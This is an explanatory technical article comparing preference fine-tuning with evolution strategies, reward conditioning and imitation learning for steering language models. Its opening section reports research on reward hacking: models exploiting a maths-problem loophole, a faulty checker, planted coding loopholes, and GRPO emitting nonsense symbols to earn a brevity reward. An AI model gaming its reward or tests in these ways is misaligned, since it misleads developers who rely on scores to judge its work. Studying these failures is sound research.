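# Neuroevolution, decision transformers and imitation learning as ways to direct language-model behaviour

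## Preference-based fine-tuning and its known faults

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Sampling one token after another produces a reply, so the model also determines the probability of every complete reply to a prompt. Researchers call this mapping from prompts to reply probabilities a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries different actions and learns to favour those that earn a higher numerical reward. Steering a language model means changing its policy so that the replies people want become more probable.

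Developers mostly direct a language model's behaviour by preference-based fine-tuning, which trains the model on judgements of which of two or more replies is better, or by training on some other reward. Both rely mainly on reinforcement learning, but there are other methods. Neuroevolution improves a neural network by varying it at random and keeping or weighting the variants that score well. A decision transformer learns to predict which actions went with which total reward, and its user then asks for actions that go with a high total. Imitation learning trains a policy from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, without being given a reward. The case for each rests largely on the standard method's faults.

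### From raw text to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting model can reproduce a great deal of information but makes a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

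Three further stages usually follow. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in example replies, which teaches the model the format of question and answer. Preference fine-tuning then adjusts style and the subtler qualities that people like but find hard to specify. The last stage is reinforcement learning on checkable rewards, where a program checks whether a mathematical answer is right or code passes its tests. The first two stages took their familiar form in OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022. People preferred the replies of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger (Lu, Fang and colleagues, *Alignment and Safety in Large Language Models*, 2025).

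### The reward, the penalty and the best policy

Human judges are too slow and expensive to score every reply a model produces during training, so developers train a second network, called a reward model, that reads a prompt and a reply y and returns a score r(y). They fit it to human comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))). The formula depends only on differences in score, so it determines how replies to a prompt compare but not how good any of them is in absolute terms.

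Training then looks for the policy p that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(p ‖ p₀)

Here p₀ is the starting model, and the KL divergence measures how far the reply probabilities have moved from it, as the average of log(p(y)/p₀(y)) over replies drawn from p. The number β sets how heavily that movement is penalised. A high β keeps the model close to p₀, which helps preserve its useful abilities and keeps its replies similar to those the reward model was trained on.

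This problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

p(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

The sign ∝ means that the expression is divided by a constant, Z, so that the probabilities add up to one. To prove that this distribution is optimal, we call it p* and rewrite the objective as β·log Z − β·KL(p ‖ p*). The first term does not depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p = p*, so p* is the best choice of p.

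Suppose a prompt has only three possible replies. One is honest, one flatters the user, and one is worthless but contains something that causes the scorer to rate it too highly.

| Reply | Starting probability | Score | Probability at β = 0.1 | Probability at β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Flattering | 0.39 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Fools the scorer | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.11 | 0.54 |

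The average score rises from 0.74 to 0.79 and then to 0.90, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement. The model's replies change because training multiplies the starting odds between any two replies by exp(difference in score/β). The worthless reply scores 0.3 higher than the honest one, so its odds relative to the honest reply grow by a factor of about 20 at β = 0.1 and about 400 at β = 0.05. Halving the penalty squares the factor, and a reply that started with a one-in-a-hundred chance becomes the most likely one.

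Nobody can list every possible reply of a real model and compute Z, so practical algorithms approximate the solution. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples replies, compares each reward with a prediction from another network, and limits how much each update can change the policy. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops the prediction network and scores each sampled reply against the others to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the solution to express the reward as β·log(p(y)/p₀(y)) plus a constant. The constant cancels when two replies are compared, so DPO can train the policy directly on human judgements, without a separate reward model. Training on checkable rewards replaces the reward model with a program and commonly uses GRPO or a variant. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes DPO and GRPO as the standard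 choices.

These algorithms do not reach p*. Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the highest reward attainable at each level of KL divergence for two tasks, summarising posts and answering harmful prompts safely, on models of one and seven billion parameters. PPO, GRPO and DPO all fell well short of it. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N replies and returns the one with the highest score, came close, but it needed almost 10,000 replies per prompt at the highest KL levels. There is therefore room for a better optimiser, though whether one is desirable depends on how good the reward is.

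### Over-optimised rewards

The most serious complaint is that a reward model only approximates what people want, and training pushes the policy towards the replies on which the approximation is wrong. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its outputs, and then optimised policies against the smaller models. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), gold reward at first rose with the square root of the KL divergence, then stalled or fell. For best-of-N sampling, the curve has roughly the form a·√KL − b·KL, which peaks at KL = (a/2b)². *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that DPO shows the same pattern even though it does without a reward model, sometimes before the first pass through the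 data is complete.

Later experiments produced steeper falls. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a loophole that let it collect reward without solving them. The reward used in training reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps. The true reward, measured with the loophole closed, peaked at 0.505, then fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data and to zero after two. This is reward hacking, getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The training run included a KL penalty, but a very small one.

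Checkable rewards help only as far as the checker is sound. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), GRPO training against a faulty checker raised the share of replies that the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern, though each used only 320 sampled replies. Before reinforcement learning began, 56% of the accepted replies were already wrong, so training started with many wrong replies to reward.

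The closed-form solution shows why weak penalties are dangerous. If the score is the true worth of a reply plus an error, then exp(score/β) is exp(worth/β) multiplied by a distortion factor, exp(error/β). If the worthless reply in the table deserved 0.2 instead of 1.0, its distortion factor is about 3,000 at β = 0.1 and about nine million at β = 0.05. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a general version of this result and show that averaging several reward models removes the errors they make independently but leaves the ones they share. More preference data also helps, but slowly. Aouad and colleagues' theory predicts that the attainable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, and their experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons fit that curve closely. If this relationship held exactly, doubling the gain attainable with a thousand comparisons would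 take about a trillion comparisons.

An imperfect reward does not always lead to collapse. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a scorer that adds the same number of extra points to every reply. The scores are all too high but still rank the replies correctly, so picking the top-scoring reply does no harm. Errors do damage when they favour particular bad replies that the model can produce.

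### Credit, luck and sameness

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) make further criticisms of reinforcement learning itself in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*. They were arguing for a rival method, but others report the same difficulties. Qiu and Gan's team had seen GRPO earn a reward for brevity by producing nonsense symbols.

One known fault is poor credit assignment. A reply may run to thousands of tokens but receive a single score at the end, which does not show which tokens deserved it. GRPO in its usual form gives every token in a reply the same credit or blame. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) illustrates the problem with a database query that fails because it reads from a table, "telefone", that does not exist. The correct words in the query are penalised as much as the wrong table name. Manvi, Hong and Frans (2026), in *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning*,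 say that such sparse rewards make training on long tasks unstable and inefficient, and propose a network that estimates the value of each token using information hidden from the policy. A survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), counts 56 core methods for assigning credit, which suggests that none has solved the problem. Qiu and colleagues also cite work suggesting that finer credit may not help much.

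Another fault is that two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can give different results. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05, or five percentage points, between such runs. With that much spread, confirming a five-point improvement takes 16 runs of each version, and confirming a two-point improvement takes about 99. Many published comparisons use far fewer. The spread varies considerably between set-ups, though. Three nearly identical runs in *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) ended within about two points of one another.

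For safety, the timing of bad behaviour may matter more than the final score. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models on coding problems with planted loopholes and recorded the step at which half of the sampled replies were hacks. They ran each of eight training recipes ten times. The median step from five of the runs differed from the median of the other five by 24% on average, so a developer who had run a recipe five times could only roughly predict when the next run would reach that point.

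The last complaint is that a fine-tuned model loses diversity and gives much the same reply each time. The objective causes some of this, since lowering β moves probability towards the top-scoring replies even when others are acceptable. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that diversity keeps falling throughout training without a KL penalty, and that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

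But imitation may cause some of the loss of diversity blamed on reinforcement learning. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, measured how much 16 replies to the same prompt differed in meaning after each stage of training the open Olmo 3 models. The version trained to reason at length lost 62% of the pretrained model's diversity at SFT and another 4% at DPO, then regained 4% under reinforcement learning. The version trained to answer directly lost 38% at SFT, a further 23% at DPO and 5% under reinforcement learning. Models that skipped SFT and DPO and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. In this family, the largest single loss came from imitation, which weakens the case for recommending it as the cure for sameness. The researchers link that loss to narrow data, since the reasoning model had copied only two teachers.

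### Three questions to ask of an alternative

Poor credit assignment and erratic runs come from the optimiser, so a different optimiser might cure them, but over-optimisation comes from the reward. The calculation for the three replies did not depend on PPO or GRPO, and any method that perfectly maximised the same objective at β = 0.05 would give the worthless reply the same probability of 0.54. An alternative can do better only by using a different signal or by reaching a different policy from the same signal.

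We should therefore ask where each method's training signal comes from, where random variation enters, and what someone chooses when the model is in use.

| Method | Source of the signal | Where variation enters | Choice at the time of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for replies the model samples | Tokens | The prompt |
| Evolution strategies | Rewards for replies from randomly altered copies of the model | Weights | The prompt |
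| Reward conditioning | Recorded replies with scores or labels attached | Tokens, when someone collects the replies | The prompt and the score wanted |
| Imitation learning | Demonstrations | Nowhere in plain SFT; tokens in methods that sample from the model | The prompt |

Evolution strategies are the form of neuroevolution that adds random noise to a network's weights, the numbers inside it, and moves them towards the noise that scored well. They can use the same reward as GRPO but search differently. Reinforcement learning makes a random draw at every token, so a long reply contains thousands of them. Qiu and colleagues instead draw the noise once for each altered copy of the model, then have that copy always write its most probable token. They argue that this makes the results steadier and reward hacking less likely. The steadiness follows fairly naturally from the design, but the resistance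 to hacking is much less obvious because the reward has not changed.

Reward conditioning applies the idea of the decision transformer to language models. Developers train the model on replies labelled with their score or quality, including bad ones, and then prompt it with the label they want. One set of weights can in principle produce replies of several grades, so part of the decision about which grade to produce can wait until the model is used. A person or a model must still assign the labels, and a scoring error can label a worthless reply as excellent.

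Imitation learning does not use a score, which removes the most direct route to over-optimisation. It is also the least novel of the three methods, because nearly every assistant has already been trained this way through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Taken at face value, a proposal to train language models by imitation is therefore a proposal to stop after SFT. Methods that go beyond copying the next token of somebody else's reply are less developed, such as having the model write its own replies and learn from how they differ from the demonstrations.

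## How evolution strategies train a language model

Evolution strategies (ES) improve a model's weights by trial and error instead of calculating how each weight affected the result. Ingo Rechenberg's 1965 version randomly changed one candidate solution, compared the result with the original and kept the better of the two, as Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues recount in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (2026). Later versions instead moved the original towards a weighted average of all the candidates.

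For years researchers used such methods only on small neural networks. In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI scaled them up to deep networks that played video games and controlled simulated bodies, with results comparable to reinforcement learning. Qiu and colleagues report that follow-up work reached networks with three or four million weights.

Language models have billions of weights, and theory suggested that ES would fail on them. In 2019 Anirudh Vemula and colleagues compared how much exploration is needed when varying a network's weights and when varying its actions. As Qiu and colleagues summarise the result, the amount needed when varying weights grows with the square of the number of weights. By that rule, going from three million weights to seven billion would multiply it by more than five million. Researchers who wanted to evolve language models therefore worked with far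 fewer weights. One group evolved only the 325 weights of a final layer, and another up to 1,600 weights in a small add-on module.

The same analysis also gave a reason for hope, because the work involved in varying actions grows with the fourth power of the task's length, and a reply of several thousand tokens is a very long task. Qiu and colleagues varied every weight in models of up to eight billion parameters, using only 30 altered copies per step. They say that earlier studies needed 10,000 copies or more for much smaller networks. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) puts Salimans's largest population at 1,440, which is still 48 times as many as Qiu and colleagues used.

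### One step of the algorithm

Write θ for the list of all the model's weights. Each step of Qiu and colleagues' algorithm has four parts.

1. For each of N copies of the model, draw a list εₙ of random numbers, one per weight, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Add σεₙ to the weights, where σ is a small number that sets the size of the noise.
2. Have each copy answer a batch of prompts and record its average reward, Rₙ. The copy always writes its most probable next token (greedy decoding), so any difference in reward between copies comes from their weights.
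3. Turn the rewards into z-scores by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation: Zₙ = (Rₙ − mean)/(standard deviation).
4. Update the original model: θ ← θ + α·(1/N)·Σ Zₙεₙ, where α sets the size of the step.

The algorithm then discards the copies and starts the next step from the new θ. Dailey and colleagues ran this algorithm on a seven-billion-parameter model with N = 30, σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005. Each copy answered 800 problems, so each step required 24,000 replies, and a full run had 500 steps.

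Suppose the model had a single weight and we drew four copies.

| Noise ε | Reward | Z-score | Z-score × noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| −0.5 | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| −1.0 | 0.2 | −1.34 | 1.34 |

The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.224. The last column averages 0.78, so the weight rises by 0.78α, or about 0.0004 with the α that Dailey and colleagues used. The copies that did badly contribute as much as those that did well, because a low reward for a lower weight is also evidence that the weight should rise. Adding 10 to every reward, or doubling them all, would not change the step.

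Close to θ, the reward of a copy is roughly R(θ) + gσε, where g is the slope of the reward. Multiplying this by ε and averaging over many draws leaves roughly gσ, because ε averages zero and ε² averages one. The average therefore points in the direction that increases reward, and ES finds it without computing a derivative. Strictly, ES increases the average reward of models sampled around θ rather than the reward of θ itself. That average changes smoothly even when each answer either passes or fails, so ES can learn from a pass-or-fail check. Reinforcement learning can too, because it averages over sampled replies.

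### Storing seeds instead of noise

Each copy of a seven-billion-parameter model needs seven billion random numbers. At two bytes each, they would fill 14 gigabytes, and the numbers for 30 copies would fill 420 gigabytes. Qiu and colleagues, like Salimans's team before them, avoid storing these numbers. A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from an integer called the seed, and the same seed always produces the same numbers. The program therefore stores only the 30 seeds and regenerates the numbers whenever it needs them.

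To test a copy, the program resets the generator to that copy's seed and adds noise to the model's own weights, one layer at a time. It runs the prompts, resets the generator again, and subtracts the same noise. After collecting all the rewards, it regenerates each copy's noise a third time, multiplies it by that copy's z-score, and adds the result to the weights. It never needs extra memory for more than one layer's noise.

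ES saves more memory by not using backpropagation, the usual method of working backwards through a network to find how each weight affected the output. Backpropagation requires storing intermediate results from the forward pass, and the optimisers normally used with it store further numbers for every weight. ES needs only enough memory to run the model. Machines working in parallel can also share results by exchanging seeds and scores instead of billions of numbers.

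### Cheaper and narrower searches

MeZO, which Sadhika Malladi and colleagues published in 2023, gets by with a single noise vector per step. It scores the model once with the noise added and once with it subtracted, then moves the weights along ε in proportion to

(R(θ + σε) − R(θ − σε)) / 2σ

The table above contains such a pair, in which noise of 1.0 scored 0.8 and noise of −1.0 scored 0.2. At σ = 0.001, the estimated slope is therefore 0.6/0.002 = 300. Kaya and Hashemi point out in *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026) that anything that affects both scores equally, such as an unusually hard batch of prompts, cancels in the subtraction. MeZO usually used the log-probability of a known correct answer as its score, which makes it a way to do supervised fine-tuning (SFT) without backpropagation. It saved a great deal of memory, but Qiu and colleagues note that it performed no better than other methods.

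Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *ESSA*, take the opposite approach to Qiu's team and search very few numbers. They first use SFT to train low-rank adapters, each a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a frozen weight matrix. They then use singular value decomposition to split each thin matrix into two rotations and a short list of stretching factors, called singular values. They freeze the rotations and evolve only the singular values. For Qwen2.5-7B, this means evolving 1,792 numbers instead of seven billion, since the model has 28 layers, with four adapted matrices per layer, two thin matrices per adapter and eight singular values per thin matrix.

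CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation), a more elaborate form of ES, becomes practical with so few numbers. It keeps a table of how far the noise should vary each number and which numbers it should vary together, and revises the table according to how the copies rank. The table has about 1.6 million distinct entries for 1,800 numbers, but would have more than 10¹⁹ for seven billion weights.

Searching a small space may matter more than using an elaborate optimiser. When Korotyshova and colleagues tried several gradient-free optimisers on the same singular values, plain ES did best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and another simple random search did best on a harder set. They kept CMA-ES because it made faster early progress without having its step size tuned for each task. The directions learned in SFT contributed only modestly, since with the same number of steps the search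 reached 83.8% on GSM8K using those directions and 82.3% using random ones. ESSA also runs on weights rounded to four bits, so a single processor can evaluate a 72-billion-parameter model.

Sarkar and colleagues wanted to use very large populations of model copies, with noise added to all the weights, but hardware was an obstacle. A graphics processor works efficiently when it fetches a number from memory once and uses it in many multiplications. If every copy has its own noisy weights, the processor must fetch a different set for each. Qiu and colleagues reduce the problem by using few copies and giving each one hundreds of prompts.

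Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, changes the noise instead. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, it draws two thin random matrices, A with m rows and B with n rows, each with r columns, and uses

E = ABᵀ/√r

as the noise. This takes (m + n)r numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix of width 4,096 and r = 1, it means 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The processor never has to build E, because the layer's output for an input x is

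(W + σE)x = Wx + (σ/√r)·A(Bᵀx)

The first term takes much more computation than the second, but all the copies share W, so the processor can compute the first term for the whole population in one efficient operation. Only the second term needs separate noise for each copy. Sarkar and colleagues report that the method reaches up to 91% of the speed of running the model on a batch of inputs, and trains about a hundred times faster than standard ES at large population sizes.

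With r = 1, each copy's noise can shift a layer's output along only one direction, but the update sums the noise of many copies. The update's rank, the number of independent directions it covers, can be as high as the smallest of Nr, m and n. For a layer of width 4,096, a population of 4,096 is enough to cover every direction. ESSA cannot cover every direction with any population size, because its updates stay within the directions it froze at the start.

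Low-rank noise has a drawback, though usually a small one. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, when rewards change linearly with the weights, rank-one noise adds only 0.098% to the variance of the estimate at width 4,096. They also prove that the average update need not point uphill on any fixed objective, and they construct a function on which it pushes the weights away from a true maximum. That example relies on noise large enough to reach regions where the function curves in complicated ways. For quadratic functions, the average update is exactly right at any rank.

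Kaya and Hashemi found a larger saving in the scoring. EGGROLL normally scores each noise matrix twice, once added to the weights and once subtracted from them, as MeZO does. They scored each matrix once and compared its score with the average score of the other copies, which is very close to how Qiu and colleagues subtract the mean. With equal training time, this method did significantly better than EGGROLL in 11 of 14 settings and significantly worse in none. On GSM8K, it gained 14.1 percentage points for an eight-billion-parameter model.

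### Pretraining without backpropagation

Sarkar and colleagues also used EGGROLL to train a small language model from scratch, choosing a design that backpropagation would handle badly. The model is a recurrent network that reads text one character at a time while updating an internal state, and it stores its weights as eight-bit integers. It has no activation functions, which normally let a network compute more than a linear formula. Instead, it is nonlinear because values that exceed the eight-bit range are clipped.

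With a population of 1,048,576, the model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a baseline trained by backpropagation. This loss is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

The experiment shows that ES can train a language model from scratch, given enough compute, in a form that would be very awkward to train otherwise. It does not show that ES is the better optimiser, because the evolved model and the baseline differed in architecture, number format and training method all at once. The two models had the same number of layers, the same width and the same number of text sequences per step, but the baseline was a Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, and it used 32-bit numbers. The baseline also used plain stochastic gradient descent, whereas developers normally train Transformers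 with adaptive optimisers such as Adam. The evolved model took about 180 times as many GPU-hours as the baseline.

A population of two did far worse on the same data. Learning a language from scratch evidently needs many copies, so fine-tuning must succeed with only 30 partly because the model is already pretrained.

### Why thirty copies can be enough

Thirty random directions provide very little information about a space of seven billion dimensions. Dailey and colleagues split each ES step into a part along the gradient, the direction in which reward rises fastest, and a part at right angles to it. In the simplest version of their analysis, the part along the gradient has an average length of α, and the other part has a length of about α√((d − 1)/N), where d is the number of weights and N is the number of random directions. With d at seven billion and N at 30, the model moves about 15,000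 times as far at right angles to the gradient as along it.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) concludes from similar reasoning that direct ES is ineffective and unstable on large language models, and that the search should stay within a small space of relevant directions. But this follows only if sideways movement lowers the reward, and we can estimate by how much. Averaging over N copies leaves random movement with a variance of about α²/N in every direction. In a direction where the reward curves downwards with curvature q, that movement lowers the reward by qα²/(2N) on average. The total loss is α²/(2N) times the sum of the curvatures over all directions, so the number of weights affects it only through that sum.

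If nearly all directions are flat, the sum of the curvatures can be small even with billions of directions. The uphill part of the step adds about α times the slope to the reward, so the step increases the reward overall once N exceeds α × (sum of curvatures)/(2 × slope). More copies then reduce the sideways movement further but add little reward. Dailey and colleagues saw this when they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles. The improvement per step rose with the population and levelled off at around 30 copies.

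There is independent evidence that few directions matter in fine-tuning, a property known as low intrinsic dimension. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) cites work in which fine-tuning succeeded inside a small random subspace of the weights, and another study that taught a model mathematical reasoning by changing only 13 parameters. ESSA's good results with random directions are consistent with this. However, weight changes that don't affect the training reward (Sudoku scores, for example) could still alter the model's behaviour on other tasks.

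Gan and Isola's experiments suggest that good models are plentiful near the pretrained weights. They added random noise to Qwen2.5 models of between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters and measured how often a single draw improved performance on a task. The proportion rose steadily with model size. Improvements were rare around small models but common around large ones, where they formed what Gan and Isola call a thicket. Noise that helped with one task tended to hurt performance on others.

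RandOpt turns this into a training method that does very little searching. It draws thousands of noise vectors, adds each to a copy of the model, keeps the 50 best copies and has them vote on each answer. With 2,000 draws, it brought Olmo-3-7B-Instruct to 70% accuracy on Countdown, a puzzle that asks for arithmetic reaching a target number, in 3.2 minutes on 200 processors. The method achieved almost nothing on networks without pretraining.

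Some of the improvements are shallow. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's gains on GSM8K for a three-billion-parameter model. In 19.0% of the test problems, the original model had already found the right answer but had written it in a format the checker rejected. In another 12.3%, its answer had been wrong. Random noise can evidently fix a model's formatting, which is useful but much less impressive than finding new ways to reason.

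Larger models were also easier to evolve in experiments that varied the population size. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared populations of 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies on GSM8K. A model with half a billion parameters eventually got worse with 8 or 16 copies but kept improving with 32 or 64. For models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, populations of 16, 32 and 64 gave similar results.

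Thickets cannot be the whole explanation, though, because ES keeps improving the model even when almost none of the altered copies are better. Dailey and colleagues tracked how many of the 30 copies beat the unaltered model at each step. Many did at first. Partway through training on Sudoku, almost none did, yet the unaltered model kept improving. The worked example shows how this can happen. If the unaltered model had scored 0.9, all four copies would have been worse, but the step would still have been 0.78α, because the formula does not include the unaltered model's score.

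In a space with billions of dimensions, random noise vectors all have nearly the same length. Every copy therefore loses roughly the same amount of reward from being moved that far, and subtracting the mean removes this shared loss. The remaining differences show which directions were less bad. Dailey and colleagues also tried noise a quarter or a tenth as large, which did produce some copies better than the original, but training was slower. Even tiny changes to the weights make rewards fluctuate slightly, and with small noise those fluctuations hide the real differences. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked, but less well than averaging all of them.

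The kind of reward also affects how many copies are necessary. Cho and Han (2026), in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, set out to explain why MeZO had succeeded with one pair of copies when Qiu and colleagues used 30 copies. MeZO's log-probabilities vary continuously, so two copies almost never tie. A reward that counts correct answers in a batch of B problems can change only in steps of 1/B, and a tied pair provides no information. Cho and Han estimate the probability of a tie as

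q ≈ 1/√(4πB·p(1 − p)(1 − ρ))

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ measures how far the two copies succeed and fail on the same problems. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model with 16 problems per batch, they observed ties in 19% of pairs. The chance that two independent pairs both tie is then under 4%. Across 12 combinations of model and batch size, between two and five pairs were enough to give at least a 95% chance of some signal.

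Training with two pairs still failed in practice, and Cho and Han traced the failure to the z-scores. Any two unequal numbers have z-scores of −1 and +1, so a difference of one correct answer moves the weights as far as a difference of ten. When they used the raw reward differences instead, training with two pairs no longer collapsed on any of the three models and two tasks they tried. Accuracy improved in every case except the smallest model on GSM8K, where it held steady.

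The z-score formula can also move the update away from a helpful noise vector, which is worse than losing the scale. Suppose both noise vectors helped, one by a single correct answer and the other by three. The first still gets a z-score of −1, so the update moves away from it. The score of a pair is already a difference, with zero meaning no effect, so subtracting the mean removes information. The subtraction is useful in Qiu and colleagues' version because they score single copies, whose rewards have no such natural zero. Cho and Han's result therefore explains why a small population of pairs can fail, but it does not show that Qiu's version could work with four copies instead of 30.

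## How evolved models compare with reinforcement learning on tasks

Evolution strategies (ES) can improve a language model with only 30 altered copies per step. But reinforcement learning already improves language models, so ES is worth considering as a way to direct their behaviour only if it learns about as well from the same reward. Nearly all the evidence on this comes from mathematics and puzzles, where a program can check the answers.

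### Countdown and its weak baselines

A result on the arithmetic puzzle Countdown drew attention to ES. Given 100, 50, 6 and 3, for example, a model can reach a target of 950 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Qiu and colleagues trained seven models on 200 such problems and tested them on 2,000 others. They used the same ES settings for every model, but for PPO and GRPO they tried four combinations of learning rate and KL penalty on each model and kept the best. All the methods sampled the same number of replies, and PPO and GRPO also ran backpropagation on theirs, so extra computation does not explain ES's higher accuracy. The first version of the paper gave these accuracies, in per cent, with the better of two group sizes shown for GRPO.

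| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 54.2 | 66.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 14.5 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 39.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

ES beat the best reinforcement learning run on all seven models, by 2 to 28 percentage points. The smallest Qwen model barely improved with GRPO, apparently because GRPO compares replies to the same prompt, and the comparison gives no information about correctness when every reply is wrong. If a model solves one problem in a thousand, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight replies will contain a correct one.

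The revised version of the paper undermines this explanation. It adds GRPO and Dr. GRPO baselines from VERL, a more mature reinforcement learning library. Dr. GRPO is a variant without the KL penalty or the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Both baselines also used groups of eight, yet they scored 13.0% to 13.5% on the smallest Qwen model. ES's lead on that model fell from 14 points to about one, a gap that could easily be chance in a test of 2,000 problems. On the three-billion-parameter Qwen model, its lead fell from 28 points to 17 (60.5% against 43.8%), which is still large.

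Qiu and colleagues tuned the weaker baselines but ran the stronger ones, which used VERL, on default settings. On the smallest model, the choice of software therefore mattered far more than the search over settings. Tuning the VERL runs might have narrowed the remaining gaps further.

An independent test at Berkeley also suggests that the disagreement is about how well GRPO can do, rather than about the ES result. In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compared Qiu's version of ES with VERL's GRPO. On Countdown with the one-billion-parameter Llama model, their ES run reached 15.2%, close to the 16.8% that Qiu and colleagues had reported. But their GRPO run reached 37.6%, compared with 14.5% in the first version of Qiu's paper.

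On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, Qiu's team first reported 37.3% for ES and 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues at Berkeley later measured 53.0% and 56.4%. The Berkeley figures are the highest validation scores during training, which inflates the results for both methods, but this can hardly explain why GRPO's score rose by 42 points and ES's by only 16.

The Countdown results therefore show that ES can learn from a reward given only at the end of a reply, and that the same settings work on seven different models. The second finding is a practical advantage, because reinforcement learning usually needs more tuning. The evidence that ES learns better than a good implementation of GRPO is much weaker, though the result for the three-billion-parameter model gives it some support.

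### Mathematics and other puzzles

Abdi and colleagues also trained both models on GSM8K and on two sets of harder competition problems, MATH and OlympiadBench. GRPO scored higher in five of the six comparisons, by 0.3 to 4.1 points, and ES scored 1.4 points higher in the other. Different random seeds alone can produce gaps of this size, but GRPO also scored higher in both Countdown comparisons, so it probably has a small general lead. The paper describes ES as within three or four points of GRPO, but the gap on Countdown with the Llama model was 22 points. The paper's main criticism of ES is that it damaged the model's older abilities.

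Qiu and colleagues used ES to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics and compared it with three public models that other teams had trained by reinforcement learning. Across five benchmarks, ES was competitive but not clearly ahead. They had no separate validation set and chose which ES checkpoints to report partly by their benchmark scores, which makes the ES results look somewhat better than they would on new problems. They say this is standard practice in the literature, so the results for the reinforcement-learning models may be inflated in the same way. One of those models was also trained on a different set of problems.

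The largest gains came on two puzzles, ARC-AGI and Sudoku. In ARC-AGI, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A 14-billion-parameter model, which had to write the rule as a Python function, went from 0.2% to 29.5% after 1,500 steps with 50 copies. On four-by-four Sudoku, which is smaller than the usual nine-by-nine, a three-billion-parameter model went from about 2% to 69.5% according to the main text, or 66.5% according to the appendix.

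The starting scores may understate what the models could already do. In Qiu and colleagues' Sudoku example, the untrained model returned the sample grid from the prompt. Some of the improvement may come from learning to attempt the puzzle at all. In Gan and Isola's experiments, random noise similarly fixed the formatting of GSM8K answers.

Qiu's team did not run reinforcement learning on either puzzle. For ARC-AGI, they cite a report in which GRPO brought minimal gains, but given the Countdown results, another group's poor GRPO result is weak evidence. The puzzle results show that ES can produce large improvements, but not that it improves models more than the alternatives do.

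### Training time and hardware

ESSA, a method from Korotyshova and colleagues that evolves only a short list of singular values, reached 80% accuracy on GSM8K in under 25 minutes, while GRPO took more than 50. Sarkar and colleagues describe ESSA's performance on mathematics as comparable to GRPO's, so its advantage is mainly speed.

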